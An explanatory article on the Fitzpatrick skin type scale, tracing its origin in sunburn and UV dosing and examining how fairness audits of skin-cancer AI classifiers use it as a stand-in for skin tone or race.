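# Fitzpatrick Skin Type in Fairness Audits of Dermatology AI: A Stand-in for Skin Tone, Not a Measure of Race

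## What do skin type, skin tone and race mean, and what does a fairness audit test?

Fitzpatrick skin type (FST) is a six-step scale, from I to VI, that dermatologists use to describe how a person's skin reacts to sunlight. Type I skin always burns and does not tan, while type VI skin never burns. The scale dates from 1975, and doctors still use it to choose doses of ultraviolet treatment. Computing researchers now also use it to test software that estimates from a photograph how likely a mole is to be cancerous. To check whether the software works as well on dark skin as on light skin, they need a label for the skin in each picture, and Fitzpatrick type is the usual one. Some researchers then present their results as findings about race.

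Skin type describes how skin reacts to sunlight, skin tone is its colour, and race is a social category. People often confuse all three with genetic ancestry as well.

### Skin type, skin tone, race and ancestry

A study at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York recorded several of these variables separately in a single clinic visit. For *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 patients who had come for a full skin examination. Each patient described how their skin would burn and tan after an hour outdoors without sunscreen, and their dermatologist turned the answer into a Fitzpatrick type. Two raters then held shade charts against marked spots on the body and chose the closest match. The team also used a colorimeter, a device that touches the skin and measures its colour under controlled light, on 47 patients.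 A staff member asked all the patients for their race and ethnicity in a short spoken survey.

The question about an hour in the sun is about skin type, the tendency to burn or tan. Skin type has one value for the whole person, so Weir and colleagues gave every spot on a patient's body the same Fitzpatrick type. The shade charts and the colorimeter are for **skin tone**, which is how light or dark the skin is, as a person perceives it or an instrument measures it. Skin tone varies across the body, and Weir and colleagues list many things that alter its appearance or measured value, including lighting, hair, sun damage and the blood vessels under the surface. A description of someone's skin tone should therefore include the body site and the lighting.

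The U.S. National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) defines **race** as a social and political construct, devised to sort people into a hierarchy, with divisions that shift between periods, places and political settings. It uses **ethnicity** for people from a similar national or regional background who share cultural, historical and social experiences and often believe they have common values, heritage or language.

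Racial categories in the United States have changed repeatedly. Federal standards recognised four races in 1977 and five in 1997. In 2024 the government merged race and ethnicity into one question with seven categories, including a new one for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin. A Lebanese American who counted as White under the 1997 standard falls into this new category, though their skin has not changed. The census, which must use at least the federal categories, has changed its list of races nearly every decade since 1790, and *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (Wang, 2026) reported a proposal to stop asking about race altogether. Categories also differ between countries. *Incorporating polygenic risk scores and social determinants of health across populations* points out that two people who look alike may belong to different racial categories because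 they live in different societies.

Since race is a social category, researchers usually record it by asking people. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) recommends that people classify themselves rather than be classified by observers. The National Academies committee noted criticisms that the official categories don't match how people identify in everyday life, and that self-report leaves out how others see and treat them. For some questions, such as whether a doctor takes a patient's complaint seriously, the race that others perceive may matter more than the race the patient reports.

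**Ancestry** means descent, and it has a family-tree sense and a genetic sense. The National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) explains the difference. Each parent passes on only half of their DNA, reshuffled, so most of a person's distant forebears contributed no DNA to them at all. A genome is made up of segments from a small subset of the people in the family tree, and **genetic ancestry** describes the lines along which those segments were inherited. Any label for it depends on how far back one looks. Many people of "European ancestry" trace much of their DNA to central Asia and the Middle East only 8,000 years ago, and to Africa before that. Researchers need DNA to estimate genetic ancestry and cannot get it from a patient's answer on a form or from a photograph.

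### Melanin, tanning and the measurement of colour

Skin gets most of its colour from melanin, a pigment that cells called melanocytes make in the skin's outer layer. Blood adds some red. According to *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* (Del Bino, Duval and Bernerd, 2018), a review by scientists at the cosmetics company L'Oréal, light-skinned and dark-skinned people have about the same density of melanocytes. Their melanocytes differ in how much melanin they make, what kind they make, and how they package and distribute it. Each melanocyte supplies about 40 neighbouring cells with small packets of pigment. These packets are larger and mostly single in dark skin, and smaller and mostly clustered in light skin.

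Melanin comes in a brown-black form, eumelanin, and a yellow-red form, pheomelanin. Eumelanin limits how far ultraviolet light penetrates the skin and neutralises some of the reactive molecules that the light creates. Pheomelanin protects only weakly and can add to the damage. Skin colour and sensitivity to the sun are therefore related, though colour is only one of the things that affect whether a person burns. Genes also link skin colour to ancestry only loosely. Del Bino and colleagues describe evidence that light skin evolved at least partly independently in Europe and East Asia, through changes in different genes, so two people can have equally pale skin for different genetic reasons.

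A person's inherited skin colour, without any tan, is their **constitutive pigmentation**. Dermatologists call the colour after sun exposure facultative. Researchers measure inherited colour on skin that gets little sun. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* describes the upper inner arm as a reliable site because its colour changes little with the seasons and it is easy to reach. *Focus on African diversity confirms complexity of skin pigmentation genetics* describes a study that measured tanning by subtracting the inner-arm measurement from the wrist measurement. A photograph of a mole on a forearm in August shows inherited colour and tan together, and the two can't be separated from the picture alone.

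Instruments usually report skin colour in the **L\*a\*b\* colour space**, which an international standards body established in 1976 to match human vision. It describes any colour by three numbers. L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white; a\* runs from green to red; b\* runs from blue to yellow. On skin these correspond roughly to how light, how red and how yellow the skin looks, as *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity* explains, so a sunburn shows up mainly as a rise in a\*, while extra melanin lowers L\*. The space also gives a measure of how different two colours are, written ΔE, which is the straight-line distance between them:

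ΔE = √[(L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²]

Suppose one patch of skin has L\* = 65, a\* = 10 and b\* = 18, and another has L\* = 62, a\* = 10 and b\* = 14. The distance between the two colors is √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5. The smallest distance a person can notice is about 1, according to *Dermoscopy and skin imaging light sources*, so most people would see the patches as different.

### What a skin-cancer classifier takes in and puts out

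A skin-cancer classifier is a program that has learned, from many images with known diagnoses, to tell malignant lesions (cancers) from benign ones. Its input is usually either a clinical photograph, which is an ordinary picture of the skin taken with any camera, or a **dermoscopic image**, which is taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light that shows structures just below the surface. Weir and colleagues took some of their images with the lens pressed gently against skin sprayed with alcohol, and others with the lens held clear of the skin. They used both polarised and unpolarised light, which changes how much glare comes off the surface. The lesions were 2 to 12 millimetres across, small enough to fit inside the device's opening, so these images show the lesion and perhaps a thin margin of the skin around it.

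Weir and colleagues tested ADAE ("All Data Are Ext"), a publicly available classifier for melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers. ADAE, which won a 2020 competition, combines 18 models, each trained five times on different portions of the data, and averages the resulting 90 scores into a single score between 0 and 100%. An image that scores near 0 is probably benign, and one that scores near 100% is probably melanoma.

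To turn a classifier's score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the program flags a lesion for a closer look or a biopsy. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more harmless moles, which can lead to unnecessary biopsies. The same classifier can therefore have very different rates of missed cancers and false alarms, depending on a threshold that is chosen separately from its training.

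### Comparing errors between groups

**Sensitivity** is the share of cancers that the classifier flags, and **specificity** is the share of benign lesions that it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold, and moving it to improve one usually worsens the other. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of benign lesions flagged at every possible threshold. **ROC-AUC** is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen malignant image scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two cancers score 80 and 40 and two benign moles score 60 and 30, the cancer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. ADAE reached 0.949 on the competition's test images.

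A **fairness audit** tests whether a model's error rates differ between groups of people. In a well-known example, described in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women more than 30% of the time. An average error rate for everyone would have hidden most of that gap.

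To audit a skin-cancer classifier in the same way, a researcher needs lesions with known diagnoses, the classifier's score for each lesion, a threshold, and a group label for each patient. The invented figures below are for a classifier that flags every lesion scoring 50 or more.

| | Cancers | Cancers flagged | Sensitivity | Benign lesions | Benign lesions left alone | Specificity | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
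| Group A | 100 | 90 | 90% | 400 | 320 | 80% | 0.93 |
| Group B | 50 | 35 | 70% | 200 | 190 | 95% | 0.93 |

The classifier misses 10% of the cancers in group A and 30% of those in group B. But its overall accuracy is higher in group B (90%, against 82% in group A), because most lesions are benign and it correctly classifies a larger share of the benign ones in group B. ROC-AUC is the same for both groups, which means the classifier ranks cancers above benign lesions equally well within each group. An auditor who reported only ROC-AUC would therefore find no gap.

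The most likely explanation for a pattern like this is that the classifier gives group B consistently lower scores, so cancers that would have scored 60 in group A score 45 in group B and fall below the threshold. A lower threshold for group B would catch more of them. If the ROC-AUC had been lower in group B, no choice of threshold could have fully closed the gap, and the developers would have needed a better model. A careful audit therefore reports several measures, and readers should check which one supports a claim that a classifier is "fair" or "biased".

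The choice of images also limits what an audit can find. Weir and colleagues compared ADAE's scores between skin-type groups on 587 lesions, which were presumed benign because dermatologists had just examined the patients and dealt with anything suspicious. This comparison can show whether benign lesions get higher scores in one group than in another, but it cannot measure sensitivity because the set contains no known cancers.

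### Proxies

The arithmetic in the table works for any two groups, so the meaning of the result depends on the label used to sort people into A and B. Auditors often have to use whatever label is available. Archives of skin images seldom record the patient's skin tone, let alone a colorimeter reading, and an auditor who did not collect the images cannot go back and ask the patients.

A **proxy** is a recorded variable that a researcher uses in place of one that nobody recorded. A bathroom scale and a person's own guess are both measurements of weight, one better than the other, whereas trouser size is a proxy for it. Proxies are common in medical research and often reasonable, but they can fail in ways that a rough measurement does not, because other factors affect them. Trouser size, for example, also depends on height and fashion. For genetics, the 2023 National Academies committee recommended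 that researchers measure the thing they care about wherever they can, and that those who must use a group label as a proxy explain how they use it and why it is relevant. The committee advised against using race as a proxy for genetic variation at all.

Audits of skin-cancer classifiers may use Fitzpatrick skin type as a stand-in for skin tone or for race. An auditor who uses it for skin tone may report that a classifier does worse on darker skin. This works to the extent that people of the same type have similar skin colour and people of different types have different skin colours. An auditor who uses it for race may report that a classifier does worse on Black patients, for example, when the records contain only skin type. This requires the types to sort people into the groups that they or their society would recognise as races.

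## How is Fitzpatrick skin type determined from the skin's response to sunlight?

The scale began as a way to choose a dose of light. In the early 1970s Thomas Fitzpatrick, the chair of dermatology at Harvard Medical School, and his colleagues were developing a treatment for psoriasis, a disease that causes thick, scaly patches on the skin. The treatment, called **PUVA**, combined psoralen, a drug that makes skin sensitive to light, with UVA, the long-wave part of ultraviolet light. Patients swallowed the drug and then went under UVA lamps. In a large early trial, PUVA cleared the psoriasis of 88% of patients, not counting those still in the first stage of treatment. But too much UVA burned the patient and too little left the psoriasis in place, so the doctor had to choose the first dose carefully.

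At first doctors chose the dose from the patient's hair and eye colour. Sommers, Fargo and colleagues (2019), in *Are the Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes Valid for Cancer Risk Assessment*, recount that fair-skinned patients given doses chosen this way had phototoxic reactions, the burns that light and a sensitising drug cause together. The review *Skin Carotenoids in Public Health and Nutricosmetics* explains that people with the same hair or eye colour responded very differently to the sun. Doctors also tried going by skin colour, but that misled them too, according to Goon, Banfield and colleagues (2021) in *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI*.

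### Asking about the first strong sun of the year

Fitzpatrick's method was to ask patients how their skin had reacted to sunlight in the past. He published it in a French journal in 1975 under the title "Soleil et peau" ("Sun and skin"). The doctor asks the patient to recall their first unprotected exposure to strong sun in early summer, lasting about as long as 45 to 60 minutes of noon sun at the latitudes of the United States. The doctor then asks how red the skin was 24 hours later and how tanned it was after seven days, as Del Bino and colleagues describe.

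Someone who has been outdoors a lot since April already has some protection from a tan, so the same hour of sun would leave them less red in August than in June. Sunburn takes hours to develop fully, and a lasting tan takes days.

The two answers determine the type. Someone who was red the next day and had no tan a week later is type I. Redness followed by a slight tan means type II, and redness followed by a definite tan means type III. Someone who tanned without going red is type IV. A type I patient would start PUVA on the lowest dose of UVA and a type IV patient on the highest. The questionnaire took no account of skin colour, as *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies* points out, and Fitzpatrick meant it only for people with white skin.

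Accounts of the scale's origin differ. *Fitzpatrick skin typing* (Sachdeva, 2009) traces it to a 1972 outdoor sunscreen study in Brisbane, Australia, in which Fitzpatrick sorted fair-skinned volunteers into types I, II and III by their reactions to midday sun. Both accounts may be right, since he could have taken three types from sunscreen testing and added a fourth for his psoriasis patients. Later authors usually cite the 1975 article.

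The method depends on the patient's memory. Del Bino and colleagues report that people tend to underestimate how easily they burn, and that when researchers repeated the questions a few months later, only two in three people were assigned the same type. The answers also depend on where the patient lives. Fitzpatrick worked in Boston, but Sommers and colleagues note that the sun's strength changes with latitude, so an hour of noon sun in Puerto Rico gives the skin a different dose than an hour in Massachusetts. Questions about early summer also don't apply to someone who grew up in Singapore.

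### Measuring sensitivity with the minimal erythema dose

A clinic can measure sun sensitivity directly instead of relying on a person's memory. The **minimal erythema dose** (MED) is the smallest dose of ultraviolet light that leaves a person's skin visibly red (erythema) 24 hours later. A low MED means that the person burns easily. U.S. federal regulations for sunscreen testing (eCFR) also require the red patch to have clearly defined borders.

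To find someone's MED, a tester gives several small areas of their skin different doses and looks at them the next day. *Minimal Erythema Dose (MED) Testing* (2013) describes one method. The tester sticks a patch with six holes to the inside of the patient's lower arm, covers the rest of the arm, and switches on the lamp for 20 minutes. The first hole is open from the start, and the tester opens the others after 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 minutes, so the six spots get 20, 18, 16, 12, 8 and 4 minutes of light. The patient comes back after 24 to 48 hours. If the spots that got 12 minutes or more are red and the other two are not, the patient's MED is the dose that the lamp delivers in 12 minutes.

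If the redness is hard to judge by eye, a tester can measure it with a spectrophotometer, which gives colour as L\*a\*b\* values. The protocol treats a spot as potentially burned when its a\* (red-green) value is at least 2.5 points higher than that of nearby unexposed skin.

Minutes only mean something for one particular lamp, so researchers usually report the dose as energy per area of skin:

dose = intensity × time

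The lamp in *Effects of Eight-Week Supplementation Containing Red Orange and Polypodium leucotomos Extracts*, a trial of a plant-extract supplement, gives 8.2 milliwatts per square centimetre, so in 74 seconds it delivers 8.2 × 74 ≈ 607 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²).

Some devices vary the dose with filters, so one exposure of fixed length is enough. The trial *Chocolate flavanols and skin photoprotection* used a hand-held unit with ten holes behind metal foil, where each dose was 1.26 times the one below it. The dose therefore roughly doubles every three holes, and the strongest spot gets about 8 times as much light as the weakest. Because the steps are proportional, the reading has about the same relative precision for people who burn easily as for those who do not.

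Testers often use Fitzpatrick type to decide where the dose series should start and stop. The plant-extract trial set the top dose at 607 mJ/cm² for type I, 754 for type II and 1,066 for type III. Its researchers assigned the types by measuring skin colour instead of asking volunteers about burning, a shortcut that is reliable only to the extent that skin colour matches type.

The MED is easy to confuse with the hour of sun in Fitzpatrick's question. Sommers and colleagues, for instance, define the MED as people's reported response to 45 to 60 minutes of noon sun in Boston. But that much sun is about three MEDs, according to Examine's *why do people tan differently*, which summarises Fitzpatrick's 1988 paper on the scale. One MED would then be 15 to 20 minutes of sun. MEDs differ between people, so this figure presumably describes someone pale. A person with a much higher MED may get less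 than one MED in the same hour and not redden at all.

Studies disagree on how closely skin type tracks measured MED. Sommers and colleagues cite one study of 22 people of types II to IV in which MED rose linearly with type, and another of 790 white students that found no significant correlation. *Sun Exposure and Protection Index (SEPI) and Self-Estimated Sun Sensitivity* cites two more in which self-reported type was only poorly related to sensitivity in ultraviolet tests, and adds that self-reported type is more closely related to how people behave in the sun. When patients classify themselves, the questionnaire is probably a rough guide to MED at best.

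### Two patients who look alike

Suppose two psoriasis patients, Anna and Ben, both have brown hair, blue eyes and light skin of the same shade on the inner arm. Each spends 50 minutes in the noon sun in early June. Anna is red the next day and has only a faint tan a week later, so she is type II. Ben is not red the next day and has a good tan after a week, so he is type IV.

A clinic then measures their MEDs by shining a lamp on eight spots of skin at 50, 70, 90, 110, 130, 150, 170 and 200 mJ/cm², the doses used on the lower back in *Effect of a Dihydroxyacetone‐Based Camouflage Agent on Ultraviolet‐Induced Erythema*. Anna's skin is red at every dose from 70 mJ/cm² upwards, so her MED is 70 mJ/cm². Ben's is red only at the highest dose, so his MED is 200 mJ/cm².

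A doctor who judged by hair and eye colour would start Anna and Ben on the same dose of light. A dose of 130 mJ/cm², for example, would be nearly twice Anna's MED (130 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.9) and burn her, but only about two thirds of Ben's (130 ÷ 200 = 0.65), so he would not redden. A doctor who asked how their skin reacted to the sun in June would know to start Anna on a lower dose.

Anna and Ben are invented, but the difference between them is realistic. *A Specific Melon Concentrate Exhibits Photoprotective Effects from Antioxidant Activity*, a trial of a cream and a food supplement, notes that two people with the same measured skin colour can have different MEDs. Sensitivity also depends on skin thickness and genes. Del Bino and colleagues describe a variant of the gene *IRF4*, found only in European populations, that is strongly associated with how well people tan. Another gene, *MC1R*, helps determine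 the balance between eumelanin and pheomelanin, which is less protective. Anna might have more pheomelanin than Ben.

### The table of six types

Fitzpatrick later added types V and VI to the scale for people with brown and black skin. Sommers and colleagues date the addition to an article he published in 1986. Some date it to 1988, perhaps because most later authors cite his article from that year, "The validity and practicality of sun-reactive skin types I through VI", which discusses all six types. *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the 1988 scale. The middle three columns below give its entries, and the last column gives the descriptions in common use today, adapted from the sun-exposure study mentioned above.

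| Type | Skin colour (1988) | Sunburn (1988) | Tan (1988) | Common description today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | White | Yes | No | Always burns, never tans |
| II | White | Yes | Minimal | Usually burns, tans a little |
| III | White | Yes | Yes | Sometimes burns mildly, tans evenly |
| IV | White | No | Yes | Rarely burns, always tans well |
| V | Brown | No | Yes | Brown skin; very rarely burns, tans very easily |
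| VI | Black | No | Yes | Dark brown to black skin; never burns, tans very easily |

In the 1988 columns, types IV, V and VI all have "No" for sunburn and "Yes" for tan, so a doctor can tell them apart only by looking at the patient's skin. Types I to IV all have "White" for colour, so only the patient's answers separate them. The scale therefore sorts people by their response to sunlight up to type IV and by their colour after that. Del Bino and colleagues describe the two added types partly by origin, type V as brown skin of Asian and Latin American origin and type VI as dark skin of African origin.

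This leaves no row for the many people with brown or black skin who burn. Sommers and colleagues cite a South African study in which 95.6% of 390 Black participants said they were sensitive to the sun. The researchers proposed keeping type VI for people without this sensitivity, whatever their colour. In a California survey of 2,085 Black adults, 59% could not place themselves on the scale and chose "none of the above describes me". Wording may be part of the problem, since some Black participants in another study said their skin did not tan but got darker.

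The hour of sun in the question also helps explain the many "No" entries. Goon and colleagues cite a 1979 estimate that black skin has a natural sun protection factor of 13.4, against 3.3 for light skin, so it takes about four times as much sun to burn. If the hour amounts to three MEDs for a pale person, it amounts to about three quarters of an MED for someone with four times the protection, who will not redden but probably would after an hour and a half of equally strong sun. The calculation is rough, and Goon and colleagues stress that black skin covers a wide range of shades. But it shows how "did not burn after that hour" could become "never burns", which Goon and colleagues call plainly untrue.

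The description of type IV has also changed. The 1988 table gave its colour as white. When Sommers and colleagues asked women in Philadelphia and San Juan to choose their own type, the interviewers described type IV as "beige-olive", and Groh and colleagues cite recent research in *Medical Image Analysis* that describes it as brown. A white person who tans without burning is type IV by the 1988 table, but could easily pick type III from a list where type IV is brown. Results for "type IV" in two studies may therefore cover rather different groups of people.

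### What doctors use the scale for now

Besides PUVA, doctors now treat psoriasis with narrowband UVB, a narrow range of the shorter-wave ultraviolet that causes most sunburn. According to EyeWiki's *The Fitzpatrick Scale*, a reference article for eye doctors, the doctor can base the first dose on either the patient's skin type or a measured MED, then adjust the dose as the skin responds. Sommers and colleagues cite psoriasis studies at several hospitals in which doctors dosed by type and only 2% to 3% of patients failed to improve or had to stop. A rough guide can work well here because skin type only sets the starting dose, and doctors can spot a poor guess within a few sessions.

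The scale is also common in questionnaires about sunburn and skin cancer. Sachdeva considers people of types I to III at higher risk of sun damage, melanoma and other skin cancers. Goon and colleagues accept that darker skin has a much lower risk of skin cancer, but argue against using the scale for people of colour, because the description "never burns" can lead patients and doctors to think there is little to worry about. Doctors tend to find skin cancers later in people of colour, when the tumours are larger, and these patients are more likely to die. Melanomas in dark skin also often grow in places that get little sun, so how easily a person burns may be a poor guide to their risk of cancer there.

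Skin type is also used in laser treatment. Hair-removal lasers target pigment in the hair, but melanin in the outer layer of the skin absorbs some of the energy too. Darker skin absorbs more of it and so has a higher risk of harm, according to the medical reference StatPearls. According to Sachdeva, people of types IV to VI are more likely to get blisters, scars or patches of lighter or darker skin, so knowing the type helps the operator choose a safe energy for each pulse, and longer wavelengths are safer for these patients. U.S. regulators have also authorised certain pulsed-light devices for dry eye only in adults of types I to IV, according to EyeWiki.

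The Hospitalist's *Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type as a Proxy for Skin Color* recommends keeping the scale for its original purpose of estimating the skin's response to ultraviolet light. A laser operator, however, needs to know how much melanin is in the patient's skin on the day of treatment, including any from a tan. The patient's memory of how their skin reacted to an hour in the June sun is only indirect evidence of that. So doctors, too, use Fitzpatrick type as a stand-in for skin colour.

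## Why do auditors of skin-cancer AI use it as a label for skin tone?

Auditors usually work with photographs that other people took, often years earlier, so they depend on labels that came with the pictures or that they can add themselves. Few pictures come with any information about the patient's skin or race. Fitzpatrick type is easy to add, and researchers studying face analysis had already argued for grouping people by skin instead of race.

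### Few image collections record skin tone or race

*Lack of Transparency and Potential Bias in Artificial Intelligence Data Sets* (Daneshjou, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 70 studies from 2015 to 2020 that developed or tested deep-learning programs on images of skin disease. Only 14 described the race or ethnicity of patients in any of their datasets, and only 7 gave any Fitzpatrick types. Four of those 7 had no images of types V and VI. The most popular public source, used in 28 of the studies, was the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, which did not include data on skin tone.

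In *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021) found 106,950 images in 21 freely accessible datasets. About three quarters came with the patient's age, sex and the place on the body, but only 2.1% came with a Fitzpatrick type and 1.3% with ethnicity. The team could find skin types for 2,436 images, of which ten showed type V skin and one showed type VI.

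Newer reviews had similar results. Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2024), in *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, found skin types in 3 of 54 datasets. Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues (2026), in *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, drew on 37 earlier reviews and found skin tone labels in 3 of 35 datasets. These reviews cover many of the same datasets, so their counts are not independent.

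The largest count is in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, for which Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) combined 29 public datasets into a collection of 1.1 million images. They trained a model to fill in missing information, which raised the share of images with a Fitzpatrick type by 97.1 percentage points, so at most 2.9% had a type beforehand. They estimate that types V and VI make up 5.8% of the images, compared with 43.8% of visits to dermatologists worldwide, but the 5.8% figure is based almost entirely on types the model predicted.

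Wen and colleagues suggest that collecting this information takes time and official approvals, and that nobody has agreed which details an image dataset should include.

### A scale that dermatologists already know

According to Weir and colleagues, Fitzpatrick type is the most widely used scale in both dermatology and machine learning, and people treat it as the "gold standard". Auditors who ask dermatologists to label skin can expect them to know its six types. Alipour and colleagues counted three datasets with skin information, and all three use this scale.

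Once a few datasets use a scale, later researchers have a reason to keep it. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) merged two datasets to get enough images of dark skin. One of them, Diverse Dermatology Images, gives Fitzpatrick types only in pairs (I–II, III–IV and V–VI), so they regrouped the other to match. With a different scale, they would have had to relabel every image. Outside AI, *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature* used the Fitzpatrick scale partly to stay consistent with earlier studies in its field.

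### A label that someone can add later

Researchers cannot easily add race labels to old, anonymous photographs, because people should classify their own race and the people pictured cannot be asked. Colorimeter readings are no easier to obtain, since the device has to touch the skin. *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* notes that instruments that measure melanin also cannot be used after the fact and require special equipment that is impractical on a large scale.

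Anyone can pick one of the six Fitzpatrick types from a photograph. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* (2021), Groh, Harris and colleagues had two to five hired annotators label each of 16,577 photographs from two online atlases of skin disease. The annotators left only 565 without a type. The result, Fitzpatrick 17k, is now one of the standard datasets for this kind of audit.

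A program can also do the labelling. The ISIC images in *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) came with diagnosis, age, sex and body site, but not skin tone. The researchers picked out the skin pixels in each of 17,728 images, averaged their lightness and yellowness, and combined the averages into an angle that is higher for lighter skin. They then converted the angle to a Fitzpatrick type, without asking any patient about sunburn, and counted 1,407 images (7.9%) of types V and VI.

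In a 2022 paper, Groh and colleagues proposed separate names for the two kinds of label. **Clinical FST** is the type a doctor records when seeing the patient, and **estimated FST** is the type someone assigns from a single image. The two can disagree even when nobody makes a mistake. Anna and Ben, the invented patients from the previous section, have clinical types II and IV but the same shade of skin. Someone who sees only photographs of their inner arms will give them the same type, because the photographs do not show how their skin burns or tans.

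An auditor who wants to know about skin colour is better off with a Fitzpatrick type estimated from a photo, because the estimate doesn't depend on how the skin reacts to sun, which is what Fitzpatrick designed the scale to classify.

### The argument from *Gender Shades*

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) made the case for grouping people by skin type in *Gender Shades*, the audit of gender-guessing programs described in the first section. They accept that racial labels suit some audits, such as those of programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but see two problems with using such labels for images.

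Race is a less reliable label for skin tone because people in the same racial category can look very different. Black Americans have many shades of skin, so a test on lighter-skinned Black people would be little evidence of how well a program works on darker-skinned ones. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time, so the same label can mean different things in two datasets. Earlier audits had struggled with these problems. A U.S. government test used country of origin in place of ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Another study sorted faces into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian" and concluded that ethnicity made no difference.

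Skin colour can also cause errors directly. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that default camera settings suit lighter skin, so photographs of darker-skinned people may be badly exposed and harder for a program to analyse.

Gender Shades tested gender classification programs on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person's final Fitzpatrick type, and the study counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Everyone from Senegal and Rwanda was in the darker group and everyone from Iceland was in the lighter one, but 20.8% of the South Africans were lighter and 4.9% of the Swedes were darker. Grouping people by continent would have put these South Africans and Swedes in groups that did not match their skin.

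*Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) argues more generally that a program analysing a photograph can use only what is visible in it, while race also depends on social facts that image datasets do not contain.

This is a good argument for grouping people by visible skin colour, but it does not explain why the groups should be Fitzpatrick types. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the scale for its scientific origins, which are in sunburn research, and its standing among dermatologists. They knew that it had three types for people perceived as White and only coarse divisions for everyone else, and described it as a starting point.

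According to Balestri, the companies tested responded to the audit by updating their programs and greatly reduced the gaps in accuracy, especially for darker-skinned women.

### From faces to skin lesions

*Gender Shades* already mentioned in its introduction a 2017 program that detected melanoma about as accurately as experts. It noted that nobody could measure how well such programs worked on different skin without a dataset labelled for features such as colour.

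Groh and colleagues set out to provide those labels in their 2021 paper, which cites *Gender Shades* for both its findings and its use of the scale. Of the eleven public datasets they considered, only PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection, gave any information about skin type, skin colour, race or ethnicity, and it had types for only 579 of its 1,373 patients. Using the new labels, they found that the atlases had 3.6 times as many images of types I and II as of types V and VI, and no images on type VI skin for 25 of the 114 skin conditions.

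The argument for grouping by skin colour is in one way stronger in dermatology than in face analysis, because some signs of disease that a program has to recognise, such as the redness of inflamed skin, look different on light and dark skin. It is weaker in another way, because doctors tend to find skin cancers later in people of colour, so their photographs may show larger tumours. A gap in accuracy between light and dark skin could then come partly from unequal medical care, which a label for skin colour does not record.

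Regulators have not settled on one way to label skin, though they use Fitzpatrick type in some decisions, such as the limits on pulsed-light devices. Daneshjou and colleagues note that in early 2021 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not yet approved any AI device for skin disease, and that most of the medical AI devices it had approved came with little public information about the groups they were tested on.

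In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that analyses light scattered from a suspicious lesion, for use by doctors who are not dermatologists. The agency required the manufacturer to keep testing the device after launch on patients who represent the U.S. population, including groups with few melanomas in the earlier studies. A year later, draft FDA guidance on pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, recommended the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades, along with instrument measurements of skin colour. That guidance does not apply to skin-cancer software, and in December 2025 Weir and colleagues wrote that there were still no established guidelines for measuring skin tone in image datasets.

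### How "skin type" became "skin tone"

As auditors began to use the scale for colour, some also changed its name. Shah and colleagues write out FST as "Fitzpatrick Skin Tone" and call it the most common way to represent skin tone. They later say that the scale does not measure skin tone, and that a person's type stays the same while their colour changes with sun exposure. Daneshjou and colleagues explain that the scale describes the skin's response to ultraviolet light, but their summary table has a row for "Fitzpatrick skin tone information".

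The change is less visible in other papers. *LesionTABE* (2026) describes three datasets with Fitzpatrick types as "skin tone–labelled". *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) groups types I and II as "light", III and IV as "mid", and V and VI as "dark". Barrett and colleagues, who criticise other researchers for confusing skin tone with race, describe the original scale as six colour swatches, although Fitzpatrick's original used questions instead.

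The change of name matters because readers cannot tell from the abbreviation what someone recorded. "FST IV" may mean that a patient said they tan without burning, that an annotator thought a photograph showed light brown skin, or that a program calculated a certain angle from the pixels. If a dataset records Ben's clinical type, he ends up in the "mid" group with people whose skin is much darker than his, while Anna goes into "light". The term "estimated FST" avoids some of this confusion, as does stating who assigned the types and what they looked at.

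### The case for an imperfect label

Most researchers who use the Fitzpatrick scale know about its problems, but argue that they cannot audit a model without a label for skin tone. Groh and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the scale lets researchers begin to assess fairness, although it does not cover the full diversity of skin. In 2022 they added that it allows a finer analysis than race alone would.

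Many studies don't report results separately for each skin type. Sollis and colleagues cite one review in which only 1 of 114 studies reported results for every type. In another, none of the 22 studies that trained programs on data with at least 10% skin of colour gave separate results by Fitzpatrick type. Without separate results, readers can't tell whether a program works badly on dark skin.

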